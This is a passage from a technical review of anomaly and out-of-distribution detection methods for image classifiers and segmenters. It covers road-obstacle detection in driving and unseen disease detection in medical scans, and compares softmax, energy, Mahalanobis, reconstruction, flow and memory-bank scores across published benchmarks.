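For logits of 6, 1 and 0, the maximum-logit score is −6 and the energy is −6.01. For 2, −3 and −4, they are −2 and −2.01, so both scores now rank the second image as more unusual. The two scores differ most when all K classes have equal logits, and then the gap is ln K, or about 2.9 for the 19 Cityscapes classes. With logits of 6, 6 and 6, the top softmax probability is only 33% and entropy is at its maximum, yet the maximum-logit score is still −6 and the energy falls to −7.1. These low scores are an advantage for an X-ray on the border between known diseases, because the image is ambiguous but familiar.

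Shoeb and colleagues describe a way to interpret energy as a measure of how probable the image itself is. Ordinary training does not enforce this interpretation, because the usual loss depends only on the class probabilities, which stay the same when a constant is added to every logit. Unfamiliar images may have lower logits, but training does not require this. If a crate and a real patch of road produce the same logits, no formula that uses only the logits can separate them.

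Typical levels also vary between familiar classes. Bogdoll and colleagues describe a driving method that corrects for this by standardising the maximum logit:

s(x) = −(z_c − μ_c) / σ_c,

where c is the predicted class, and μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of its maximum logit on training images. A logit of 6 scores 2 for a class that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, but −1 for a class that averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The method also suppresses the scores along class boundaries and smooths them across neighbouring pixels. It runs at 13.3 frames per second.

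All these scores also measure uncertainty, which, as described earlier, is different from unfamiliarity. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that may confidently label a picture of an aeroplane because the aeroplane has some feature that happens to separate cats from dogs. They tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. At a threshold that let 95% of familiar images pass, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed, on average across softmax, entropy, maximum logit and energy. The scores were also poor at separating familiar from unfamiliar images when the familiar ones showed several objects and so had more than one reasonable label, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

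### Dropout and ensembles

A single network gives one answer per image. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles produce several and use the spread between them.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. In Monte Carlo dropout, developers leave it on after training, run the same image through the network T times with different units off each time, and average the T sets of probabilities. In a deep ensemble, they train several networks of the same design from different random starting points, with the training data in a different order for each, and average their probabilities. With either method, the score can be the softmax or entropy score of the averaged probabilities, or the variance between the individual predictions.

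*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) sets out how to separate disagreement from ordinary doubt:

entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement.

The table works this out for two networks that divide their probability between "road" and "pavement".

| First network | Second network | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
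|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% road | 99% road | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 50% road | 50% road | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99% road | 1% road | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The second row could be a worn kerb, which is ambiguous for any network. Ensembles are meant to catch the third, where each network is confident but they disagree. If the object is a crate, however, the first row is just as possible. Both networks learned from the same street scenes with the same 19 labels. This training did not require either to learn what separates a crate from a road, and starting from different random weights does not supply that information.

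*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, explains that ensemble disagreement does not compare a new input with the training inputs. If the members are highly correlated, their spread is narrow even when their shared answer is wrong. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which separately trained members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. They still agreed under covariate shift, even as their errors grew. This result shows that the problem can occur but does not establish how often it occurs in a vehicle, because graph networks process linked data points instead of images and the paper contrasts the result with classic deep learning.

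More training data or larger models may make the problem worse. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that with unlimited familiar data, every member of an ensemble would settle on the same solution, so the members would agree even on unfamiliar objects. In their small experiment with three classes of photograph, detection got worse as they added training data. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes a related effect in experiments that compared ten groups of networks, with each group averaged into a single answer. As each group grew from one network to 64, the groups disagreed less and became worse at telling house numbers from the everyday objects in the training set.

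Shoeb and colleagues report how these scores performed on the two road-obstacle test sets described earlier. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, has a maximum of 100 and falls when false alarms outnumber the rare true ones. FPR95 is the percentage of normal pixels that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels.

| Score | Obstacle Track: AUPRC | Obstacle Track: FPR95 | LostAndFound-NoKnown: AUPRC | LostAndFound-NoKnown: FPR95 |
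|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 15.72 | 16.60 | 30.14 | 33.20 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.88 | 50.31 | 36.78 | 35.55 |
| Ensemble | 1.06 | 77.20 | 2.89 | 82.03 |

The ensemble has to flag three-quarters of the normal pixels to find the obstacles, so no vehicle could use it. Ensembles elsewhere do about as well as a single network, so these poor results probably reflect this implementation as well as the method. Dropout has a higher AUPRC than softmax on LostAndFound-NoKnown but falls well behind it on the Obstacle Track, whose night and snow scenes look less like the training images.

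All three baselines build on methods from 2016 and 2017, and their results are weak evidence of how well the best current driving detectors perform. Shoeb and colleagues attribute the poor results to overconfidence, but the underlying network matters too. When they used a newer network with a pretrained encoder, entropy alone reached an AUPRC of 42.73 on the Obstacle Track. Maximum logit matched that score and did much better than entropy on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where it reached 60.19 against entropy's 36.87.

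### Distances between features

The remaining scores skip the probabilities and ask how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Ordinary distance is a poor measure for this, because some features vary widely among normal images and others hardly at all. The Mahalanobis distance allows for the difference:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is now the list of features, μ their mean over the training images, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

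Take two uncorrelated features with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 1. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both 4 units from the mean in ordinary distance. But the first feature has a standard deviation of 2, so the point (4, 0) is only two standard deviations out:

D(4, 0) = √(16 / 4) = 2, and D(0, 4) = √(16 / 1) = 4.

The second point is the more unusual one. (Many papers omit the square root and would report 4 and 16, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

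To use this with a classifier, developers run the training images through it and compute a mean for each class and, usually, one covariance matrix shared by all classes. A new image's score is its distance to the nearest class mean. The method assumes that each class forms a single, roughly bell-shaped cloud. An image far from every cloud gets a high score, even if its softmax confidence for one class is 99%.

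### A wrong scan is easier to detect than a new disease

In the medical studies that Hong and colleagues surveyed, the Mahalanobis distance tended to do very well on contextual shift (the wrong type of image or body part) and poorly on semantic shift (an unseen disease).

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) is an early comparison of detection methods on frontal and lateral chest X-rays, retinal photographs and microscope slides. It tested three kinds of images: unrelated images, badly prepared or wrongly angled ones, and images showing a disease missing from the training data. For the third kind, the researchers trained classifiers on ten chest findings and held out four others, including lung nodules and collapsed lungs. Many methods handled the first two kinds adequately, except on the microscope slides. On the held-out chest diseases,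 no method was significantly more accurate than guessing across all the repeated trials.

The best method on average was a small, simple classifier trained on the main network's features to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. But it needs examples of unfamiliar images to learn from. Cao and colleagues tried to keep the comparison realistic by calibrating the methods on some collections of unfamiliar images and testing them on others. They suspect much of the classifier's success came from the variety of the calibration images.

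Hong and colleagues take their explanation for the weak Mahalanobis results from *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Berger, Paschali and colleagues, 2021), which compared the same methods on photographs and chest X-rays. In the photograph test, the network had learned ten kinds of object, and the unseen images were house numbers. In the first X-ray test, it had learned to separate enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs, and the unseen condition was fracture. In the second, it had learned lung opacity and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and the unseen conditions were fracture and pneumonia. The table gives the AUROC.

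| Score | Photographs | X-rays, first test | X-rays, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.939 | 0.678 | 0.458 |
| Ensemble | 0.960 | 0.704 | 0.445 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| ODIN | 0.964 | 0.841 | 0.862 |

The Mahalanobis distance went from the best score on photographs to the worst in the first X-ray test. Berger and colleagues first suspected that the X-ray network had too many features, about 401,000 compared with 41,000, but reducing the number did not help. They then plotted the features in two dimensions. The photographs formed clearly separated classes, with the house numbers apart from them, while the two X-ray classes were less distinct and the fractures overlapped with both. This overlap would explain why distance to the nearest class does little to identify fractures. Such plots can distort distances, however, so the explanation is plausible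 but unproven.

ODIN, which clearly performed best on X-rays, is a modified softmax score. It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, because that probability tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. It also divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, but Berger and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the pixel changes. ODIN did less well in later tests, even with settings tuned on unfamiliar images.

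A new disease is harder to detect than an unfamiliar type of scan, partly because most of the image still looks normal. A fractured rib changes a small area of a chest X-ray, whereas a CT slice differs from an X-ray almost everywhere. The network may also never have learned the features that distinguish the new disease. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. It had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so the features it extracted for the two animals overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

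Even when a network has useful features, the others can obscure them. When Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best separated a known set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones, the AUROC rose by over ten percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one set made detection worse on others, so choosing them properly requires knowing in advance which anomalies will occur.

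Choosing the layer at which to measure the Mahalanobis distance can also require examples of the anomaly. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, trained a classifier to recognise pleural effusion on chest X-rays without medical devices, then tested it on X-rays with pacemakers. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.571 at the last hidden layer, where it is usually measured, compared with 0.584 for softmax and 0.597 for an ensemble. At the best layer it reached 0.751. They found that layer by testing on the pacemaker X-rays, which a hospital could not do for an anomaly it had not seen. When they trained on men and tested on women, a different layer was best.

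Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest running several detectors at different depths of the network and flagging an image if any one of them flags it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on familiar and unfamiliar images, was 71% with thresholds chosen for both shifts, compared with 68% for the best weighted sum of layers. The gain is modest, and each extra detector needs its own threshold.

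### Twenty-four methods in OpenMIBOOD

The most systematic medical comparison is *OpenMIBOOD*, which applies 24 post-hoc methods to its 14 datasets. Each of the three benchmarks has its own classifier:

- one separates dividing tumour cells from look-alikes and background in microscope images;
- one names the surgical instrument in videos of gallbladder operations;
- one distinguishes people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people on brain MRI.

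Each classifier then receives images that differ from its training data to one of three degrees. The mildest show the same classes under different conditions, such as smoke during the operation or another MRI scanner. "Near" images include other tumour types, instruments from other operations, and brains with strokes or tumours. "Far" images come from a different medical field or body part, such as eye surgery for the instrument classifier. The team ranked the methods by their results on near images, because it considers failures there the most dangerous. These are the AUROC values for some of the methods.

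| Score | Tumour cells | Surgery | Brain MRI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, weighted over many layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| ViM (features and logits combined) | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis, second-to-last layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| ODIN | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
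| Energy | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Maximum logit | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The scores based on probabilities or logits perform about as well as guessing, and some perform worse. For example, the classifier's average confidence was 79% on familiar images it labelled "grasper", but 94% on images from robotic kidney surgery on pigs that it gave the same label. The features of the robotic instruments clustered near the grasper class, which explains why the classifier was so confident in these inappropriate predictions.

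There are two reasons to be cautious about the 0.96 at the top of the table. The method learns how much weight to give each layer from validation images that include unfamiliar ones, drawn from the same datasets as the test. It also seems to react largely to differences between scanners. It did much worse on a tumour type from the same scanner and institution as the training images than on one from another species, scanner and institution, where it was almost perfect. A hospital that wants to find new diseases on its own scanner faces the first case, which is harder.

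*OpenMIBOOD* also reports an exception to the pattern in the survey by Hong and colleagues. On images from a different field, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance scored 1.00 for the brain MRI classifier and 0.91 for the tumour-cell classifier, but only 0.51 for the surgical classifier, which was given images of bowel polyps and eye operations. Grossly wrong images are usually easy to detect, but a hospital can't assume this holds for its own classifier.

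The team compared the results with those on ImageNet and found that conclusions from natural images did not carry over to medical ones. Feature-based methods tended to do better on medical images, and methods based on probabilities or logits on natural ones. The team suggests this is because medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may make their features more compact. Pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.15 in the tumour-cell and surgical images, against 0.23 in ImageNet. The team leaves this explanation for future research.

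Berger and colleagues also found that rankings do not transfer, but in nearly the opposite direction, with the Mahalanobis distance best on photographs and weak on X-rays. Rankings also change within medicine. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows* (Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues, 2025) tested both scores on two medical benchmarks. On small CT images of 11 abdominal organs, softmax had an AUROC of 0.86 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.65. On brain MRI, with two tumour grades to separate, softmax had 0.47 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.81. The number of classes may be part of the reason, but the benchmarks also differ in image size, amount of training data and type of shift.

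Newer networks improve some of these figures. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) reused the tumour-cell benchmark but took the features from a general pretrained network instead of the task's own classifier. With these features, a recent version of the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.84 on the near images, up from 0.63 in *OpenMIBOOD*. It also scored 0.93 in telling children's chest X-rays from adults'. For unseen kinds of skin lesion it scored only 0.57, and the paper's new method scored 0.59.

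### The value of not retraining

Hospitals have good reason to leave a classifier unchanged. Lotfi and colleagues note that retraining may be impractical because of the computing it needs, or because regulators have approved one specific version of the model. A post-hoc score can be added without changing any diagnosis. Softmax, entropy, maximum logit and energy scores also take very little computation.

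The other methods need more computation or data than the label suggests. Monte Carlo dropout needs several passes per image, a serious drawback in a moving vehicle. Bogdoll and colleagues describe a workaround that reuses predictions from earlier video frames instead. An ensemble needs several trained networks, so Hong and colleagues class it as a retraining method. The Mahalanobis distance requires features from the training images, and a hospital that bought its classifier may not have them. Cao and colleagues also found this method much slower to set up and run than the other classifier-based methods.

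Berger and colleagues argue that using the main-task model also avoids needless alarms, because a change in the images that does not affect the model should not affect the detector either. The results on surgical videos in *OpenMIBOOD* fit this argument. Light smoke away from the instruments was hard to detect, probably because the classifier had learned to rely mainly on the instruments, and the smoke may not have affected how well it identified them.

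Dependence on the classifier's features is a weakness when an image shows a disease absent from the training data. The classifier may never have learned the features that would reveal its mistake, so the classifier and the score meant to catch its errors can fail on the same image for the same reason.

Li, Lu and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misguided, because training a network only on familiar classes doesn't require it to learn what makes other inputs different. The medical results from 2020 to 2026 largely support this conclusion for unseen diseases. It is too harsh for wrongly routed scans, where a score can be useful even if it doesn't measure exactly the right thing. A hospital could reasonably add a score to catch these scans after testing it on its own classifier with the wrong scans it is likely to receive.

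## Models that learn only normal images

Other detectors learn what normal images look like, so they rely less on the main-task model, or not at all. Developers train them on scans without visible disease or on ordinary street scenes, and in principle need no labelled anomalies. Some rebuild each new image as if it were normal and measure the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Others compare the image, or features extracted from it, with what they learned from normal images.

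### Rebuilding an image

The simplest rebuilding model is an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. An encoder compresses the image x into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder turns z back into an image x̂. Training adjusts both networks until x̂ closely matches x for normal images. The list z is much too short to hold every pixel, so the networks have to rely on the regularities of normal anatomy. They have never had to encode a tumour, so the decoder should fill its place with ordinary tissue. The anomaly score for pixel i is then the difference

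s_i = |x_i − x̂_i|.

The score for a whole image is usually the largest or the average of these differences.

The table shows three possible reconstructions of six neighbouring pixels from a brain scan, with brightness from 0 to 255. The third pixel lies in a lesion, and the fifth lies on the bright, healthy edge of the skull.

| | Tissue | Tissue | Lesion | Tissue | Skull edge | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
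| Original | 80 | 82 | 150 | 81 | 200 | 30 |
| Good rebuild | 81 | 81 | 84 | 80 | 196 | 32 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | **66** | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Copy | 80 | 82 | 148 | 81 | 199 | 30 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | **2** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blurred rebuild | 82 | 83 | 86 | 95 | 130 | 70 |
| Difference | 2 | 1 | **64** | 14 | 70 | 40 |

With the good rebuild, a threshold of 30 flags only the lesion. The copying model reproduces the lesion almost perfectly, so the lesion scores only 2, and ordinary image noise would hide it. The blurring model removes the lesion but also smears the skull. The healthy skull edge scores 70 as a result, so any threshold that flags the lesion also raises a false alarm.

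Developers find it hard to avoid both failures at once, because a longer z lets the model copy its input and a shorter one discards healthy detail. Liu and colleagues call copying the identity mapping problem and note that it gets worse as models become more powerful. One remedy is to add noise to normal training images and teach the model to remove it, so that copying the input no longer gives the right answer. Coarse blotches of noise work better than noise in single pixels. Another remedy is to hide much of the image, so that the model has to fill the gaps from their surroundings.

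Even with a perfect rebuild of the normal tissue, a lesion's score reflects only its contrast with that tissue. A lesion with a brightness of 86 in tissue of 82 would score 4, the same as the skull edge in the good rebuild. Averaging the scores across the image also hides small lesions. If 50 pixels in a 128 × 128 image each differ by 66, they raise the average by only 0.2.

### Sharper rebuilds and their cost

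Later models are mostly attempts to produce better images. A variational autoencoder encodes each image as a probability distribution and penalises distributions far from a standard bell curve. An unusual encoding can then be a second clue that an image is abnormal, but the rebuilt images tend to be blurry.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces sharper images. It trains a generator against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. AnoGAN, an early medical version, searches for the generated image that best matches each new scan, which is slow. Its successor, f-AnoGAN, trains an encoder to find the match directly. But GANs are unstable to train, and the generator may learn only part of the variation among normal images. It can then redraw healthy but less common anatomy as something else.

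A diffusion model learns to remove noise from normal images. To test a scan, developers add noise up to a chosen level and have the model remove it. The noise must be strong enough to keep the lesion from surviving in the output, but if it hides too much of the patient's anatomy, the model may return a plausible brain that is not the patient's.

Diffusion models are also slow because they clean the image in many steps. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) measured 940 milliseconds per image for a version that rebuilds the image by running its network 100 times, even on a powerful data-centre processor. Their own method takes 55 milliseconds. Instead of rebuilding the image, it measures how the model's noise estimates change over five noise-adding steps. Across six medical datasets, its average AUROC was 0.83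 for classes held out of training, compared with 0.76 for the rebuilding version. But it gives only one score per image, so it can't show a clinician where the anomaly is.

### Comparing densities and features

A normalizing flow estimates how probable an image is without rebuilding it. A chain of reversible steps, f, converts normal images or their features into values that follow a bell curve. Because every step is reversible, the model can calculate the probability density exactly:

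log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

Here p_Z is the density of the bell curve, and J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. The anomaly score is −log p(x).

An image can have a high density without being typical. Suppose normal images have 100 independent Gaussian features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The squares of these features add up to about 100 in a typical image and very rarely to less than 60. An input with every feature at 0 would have the highest density, although practically no normal image looks like that.

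Abdi and colleagues tested the flow model GLOW and obtained an average AUROC of 0.56 for held-out classes and 0.35 for images from other datasets. The second figure is worse than guessing, which means that GLOW usually scored images from other datasets as more normal than familiar ones. A flow-based score designed to measure an image's typicality reached 0.77 and 0.86 in the same tests. Shoeb and colleagues also object that rare but normal images have a low density and can cause false alarms.

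A memory bank stores examples instead. PatchCore, the best-known version, uses a network pretrained on everyday photographs to extract features from small patches of normal images. It keeps a representative selection M, and scores each new patch by the distance from its features v to the closest stored example:

s(v) = min ‖v − m‖, over all m in M.

Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this method does not assume that normal examples follow a single bell-shaped distribution. The drawback is that the bank takes up storage and has to be searched for every new image. If 5,000 normal images each supply 256 patches and the bank keeps 10% of them, it holds 128,000 patches. Comparing every patch of one new image with all of them takes about 33 million distance calculations, though search shortcuts can reduce this.

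Teacher–student detectors need no such store. The teacher is a pretrained network, and developers train a student network to reproduce its features on normal images only. The score is the gap between their outputs,

s(x) = ‖T(x) − S(x)‖²,

which should grow where the student meets something new. Each image needs only a pass through both networks. The method fails if the student reproduces the teacher's features on anomalies too, or if the teacher's features do not register the lesion in the first place.

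### Redrawing the street

In driving, image resynthesis uses the segmentation network's mistakes to detect anomalies. Suppose the network labels a crate as road. A GAN then draws a new street scene from the label map alone, so it draws road where the crate stood. The label map contains no colours, so a red car may be redrawn in blue, and simply subtracting the new image from the original would not work. The method therefore includes a discrepancy network, which compares features of the two images together with the label map, as Bogdoll and colleagues describe.

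JSRNet reconstructs only the road, using the segmentation network's internal features. Its training reduces the reconstruction error on road pixels and increases it everywhere else. A second module combines the resulting error map with the network's logits, which carry information about known classes such as cars. JSRNet is not strictly a normal-only method, because its training data includes road images with patches of noise or pieces of the image placed on the road and labelled as anomalies.

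Shoeb and colleagues report these results on the two road-obstacle test sets. DaCUP extends JSRNet, SynBoost adds uncertainty scores to resynthesis, and DOoD uses a diffusion model. The methods in the last two rows are normalizing flows.

| Method | Obstacle Track: AUPRC | Obstacle Track: FPR95 | LostAndFound-NoKnown: AUPRC | LostAndFound-NoKnown: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image resynthesis | 37.71 | 4.70 | 57.08 | 8.82 |
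| JSRNet | 28.09 | 28.86 | 74.17 | 6.59 |
| DaCUP | 81.50 | 1.13 | 81.37 | 7.36 |
| SynBoost | 71.34 | 3.15 | not listed | not listed |
| DOoD | 64.30 | 2.60 | 79.50 | 3.70 |
| Embedding Density | 0.82 | 46.38 | 61.70 | 10.36 |
| FlowEneDet | 73.71 | 0.97 | 79.75 | 2.92 |

JSRNet beats resynthesis on LostAndFound-NoKnown, whose roads resemble those in the Cityscapes training images. On the Obstacle Track, which includes night and snow scenes, JSRNet falsely flags 29% of normal pixels, compared with 5% for resynthesis. Embedding Density deteriorates even more. JSRNet and Embedding Density probably do worse there because they learned the appearance of the training roads too narrowly, so they treat unfamiliar but harmless roads as anomalies. DaCUP's results fit this explanation, since it modifies JSRNet to represent several kinds of road surface. It also adds a filter that cancels an alarm if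 the model can redraw the flagged region from its surroundings. It is unclear from the table which change helped more.

FlowEneDet, the better flow model, also learns from more than normal images, because its negative training examples are pixels that the segmentation network misclassified. The surveys disagree about SynBoost. Bogdoll and colleagues list it as requiring anomalous training data, while Shoeb and colleagues list it as working without outlier exposure.

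Shoeb and colleagues consider slowness a key disadvantage of resynthesis and reconstruction, because the system has to segment the scene, draw an image and compare the two. Bogdoll and colleagues class resynthesis and JSRNet as offline methods, but only because their developers published no speed measurements.

### Learning a normal brain

A model can find one kind of lesion without having learned much about healthy anatomy, for example by reacting to anything bright. In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2025) therefore tested how well 14 rebuilding models had learned the normal brain. They trained the models on MRI scans of healthy people, 581 from one collection and 131 from another, using one horizontal slice through the middle of each brain. They then scored the models on three measures, each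 from 0 to 1.

The Restoration Quality Index (RQI) measures how faithfully a model rebuilds healthy scans it has not seen before:

RQI = average of (1 − LPIPS(x, x̂) / 25).

LPIPS measures visual difference using a neural network's features, and values above 25 count as 25. A model that copies every image scores a perfect 1.

The Anomaly to Healthy Index (AHI) measures whether rebuilt scans of patients look like healthy scans as a group. It uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a distance between two collections of images. If F is the FID from the healthy training scans, then

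AHI = 1 − (F_rebuilt − F_healthy) / (F_diseased − F_healthy),

where F_healthy refers to unseen healthy scans. If F is 20 for unseen healthy scans, 60 for diseased scans and 40 for rebuilt ones, the AHI is 0.5. A copying model scores about 0, since its rebuilt scans are as far from healthy as the originals.

The third measure, the Healthy Conservation and Anomaly Correction Index (CACI), checks that the model changes the lesion and leaves everything else alone. It uses SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between the original and rebuilt images:

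CACI = 2 / (1/a + 1/b),

where a is the similarity in healthy regions and b is a minus the similarity inside the lesion. With similarities of 0.9 and 0.4, a is 0.9, b is 0.5 and the CACI is 0.64. For a copying model b is 0, and so is the CACI.

The team tested detection on scans with 171 abnormalities of 13 kinds and on scans of 420 people with stroke lesions. The table gives F1 and Dice scores, as percentages, for some of the models. False alarms and missed lesions both lower F1, and Dice measures how well the flagged area overlaps the outlined stroke.

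| Model | Abnormalities found, of 171 | F1 | Dice, small strokes | Dice, large strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 25 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 13.2 |
| Variational autoencoder | 90 | 11.6 | 0.2 | 20.5 |
| f-AnoGAN | 99 | 11.7 | 1.3 | 28.2 |
| Masked autoencoder | 84 | 12.4 | 3.0 | 36.8 |
| Diffusion, pixel-level noise | 114 | 14.6 | 2.8 | 23.2 |
| Diffusion, coarse noise | 133 | 23.1 | 3.5 | 52.3 |
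| PHANES | 157 | 39.1 | 5.5 | 54.4 |
| AutoDDPM | 159 | 41.5 | 8.6 | 37.8 |

The plain autoencoder had a high RQI but low AHI and CACI, as expected from a model that copies its input, and it found the fewest abnormalities. PHANES and AutoDDPM mask the regions likely to contain an anomaly and redraw only those, which preserves the healthy tissue in the image. Their scores on the three measures were among the best, and they also detected anomalies best.

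Finding 159 of 171 abnormalities does not show that a model is close to clinical use, because the criterion was lenient. A model received credit if it flagged at least 10% of the pixels in the box an expert had drawn. The best F1 was only 41.5%, and no model reached a Dice of 9% on small strokes. The Dice figures are upper limits, because the team chose the threshold that worked best on the test images.

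Bercea and colleagues found that the three measures together correlated strongly with detection performance across the 14 models. Part of this correlation follows from what the CACI measures, since a model with a high CACI changes lesions more than healthy tissue, which makes lesions stand out in a difference map. The RQI is more independent of detection, but it can mislead when used alone. Among the five weakest models, those that reconstructed scans more faithfully were worse at finding disease, presumably because they also reproduced the lesions.

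The team also asked 16 radiologists to rate 180 images each, without knowing which were real. They rated real scans only slightly more realistic than generated ones. Their realism and quality ratings agreed closely with the RQI, and their health ratings agreed somewhat less closely with the AHI. The test did not cover the CACI, which requires comparing each rebuilt image with its original.

Some apparent errors came from the labels. Experts often outline the whole region affected by a stroke, including healthy tissue, so a model that changes only the damaged part gets a lower Dice score. In other scans, a neuroradiologist could not see lesions that had been labelled, often because the patient had moved.

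### Twenty-three detectors on tissue slides

The brain study compared only rebuilding models. In *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images*, Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared 23 detectors from several families on microscope images of tissue. The real datasets covered breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, Crohn's disease in the colon and diseased glomeruli (the kidney's filtering units) in mice. They also used two industrial datasets, with damaged hazelnuts and tiles, and images of normal tissue with artificial patterns drawn on them. They trained every detector on normal images only, mostly with default settings.

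Methods that model the distribution of normal features, including memory banks, averaged an AUROC of 0.692, compared with 0.600 for teacher–student methods and 0.564 for reconstruction methods. Cui and colleagues suggest that reconstruction methods handle fine tissue detail poorly, blurring some normal images and copying some abnormal ones.

No detector was best on every dataset, and closely related ones could give very different results. DFM and DFKDE both model the distribution of pretrained features, but on large patches of colon tissue, DFM had an AUPRC of 0.995 and DFKDE 0.852, where guessing would give 0.5. On lymph nodes, where guessing would give about 0.17, DFM scored 0.503 and DFKDE 0.900. PatchCore scored 0.924 on the colon and 0.304 on lymph nodes. A family's average is therefore a poor guide to how one of its members will perform on a particular tissue.

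The better patch size depended on the tissue. Averaged over the detectors, the AUROC for mouse kidneys was 0.650 with small patches and 0.611 with large ones, probably because small patches show more detail inside each glomerulus. For colon tissue, the AUROC was higher with large patches (0.767) than with small ones (0.640), since large patches show how the tissue is arranged.

In another test, Cui and colleagues swapped the definitions of normal and abnormal. The average AUROC on large patches was 0.792 when densely spaced circles were normal and sparse ones abnormal, but 0.551 when the roles were reversed. The AUROC of FastFlow, a normalizing flow, fell from 1.00 to 0.03, which means that it gave sparse patterns higher anomaly scores even after training on them. The test had only 16 images of each kind, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It fits the evidence that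 the density a flow assigns can depend more on an image's appearance than on how closely the image matches the training data.

Detection performance can rise and fall during training, and without abnormal images developers can't tell which saved version of a model is best. On the artificial patterns, the average AUROC was 0.690 when the team chose the version using both normal and abnormal validation images, and 0.602 when it used the last version. The family averages above come from the first procedure, so they overstate the performance a hospital with only normal images could expect. The ranking is probably more reliable, because several of the feature methods, including PatchCore, don't involve choosing a saved version and so gained nothing from this procedure.

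### Matching the method to the anomaly

Liu and colleagues conclude that no family of methods is best in every case, and that developers should choose or combine methods to suit the anomaly, image type and clinical need. They suggest the following, based on their comparison.

| Family | Anomalies it suits | Main weakness | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Obvious structural changes, such as brain masses | Copies anomalies, loses detail | Moderate |
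| Variational autoencoder | Brain tumours, clear changes on CT | Blurs edges | Moderate |
| GAN | Colour and texture changes in skin or bowel | Unstable training | High |
| Diffusion model | Lung nodules, subtle polyps, blurred masses in ultrasound | Slow | High |
| Normalizing flow | Faint lung nodules, tissue changes at several scales | Difficult to train | High |
| Memory bank | Polyps, local lesions, abnormal retinal vessels | Storage and search | Moderately high |
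| Teacher–student | Small brain lesions, disturbed retinal layers | Depends on the teacher's features | Moderate |

These suggestions have not been compared on a common test, so they are better read as starting points than as measured results. At least one, Liu and colleagues' recommendation of diffusion for blurred ultrasound masses, looks doubtful. *A Multi-Source Ultrasound Benchmark Revealing the Limits of Contemporary Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Riedenauer, Kienzle and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 public ultrasound collections and tested whether detectors could locate thyroid nodules, breast lesions and liver masses. When trained on scans documented as normal, two diffusion models had pixel-level AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.68 on breast images, while PatchCore reached 0.82. EfficientAD, a teacher–student method, scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

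The ultrasound test was unusually hard because each detector had to learn many organs at once. Riedenauer and colleagues found that differences between the collections could outweigh differences between healthy and diseased tissue. Even PatchCore was far from usable. In its best thyroid result, 69% of the pixels it flagged were healthy, and it missed 42% of the nodule pixels.

No family of methods is always best, but feature comparison did better on average than rebuilding in both the tissue and ultrasound studies, so it is a sensible first choice for local lesions with an unusual texture. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison on seven medical datasets, separates models that rebuild images from those that rebuild features, whereas Cui and colleagues average both kinds together. Some of the weakness they attribute to rebuilding may therefore apply to only one kind.

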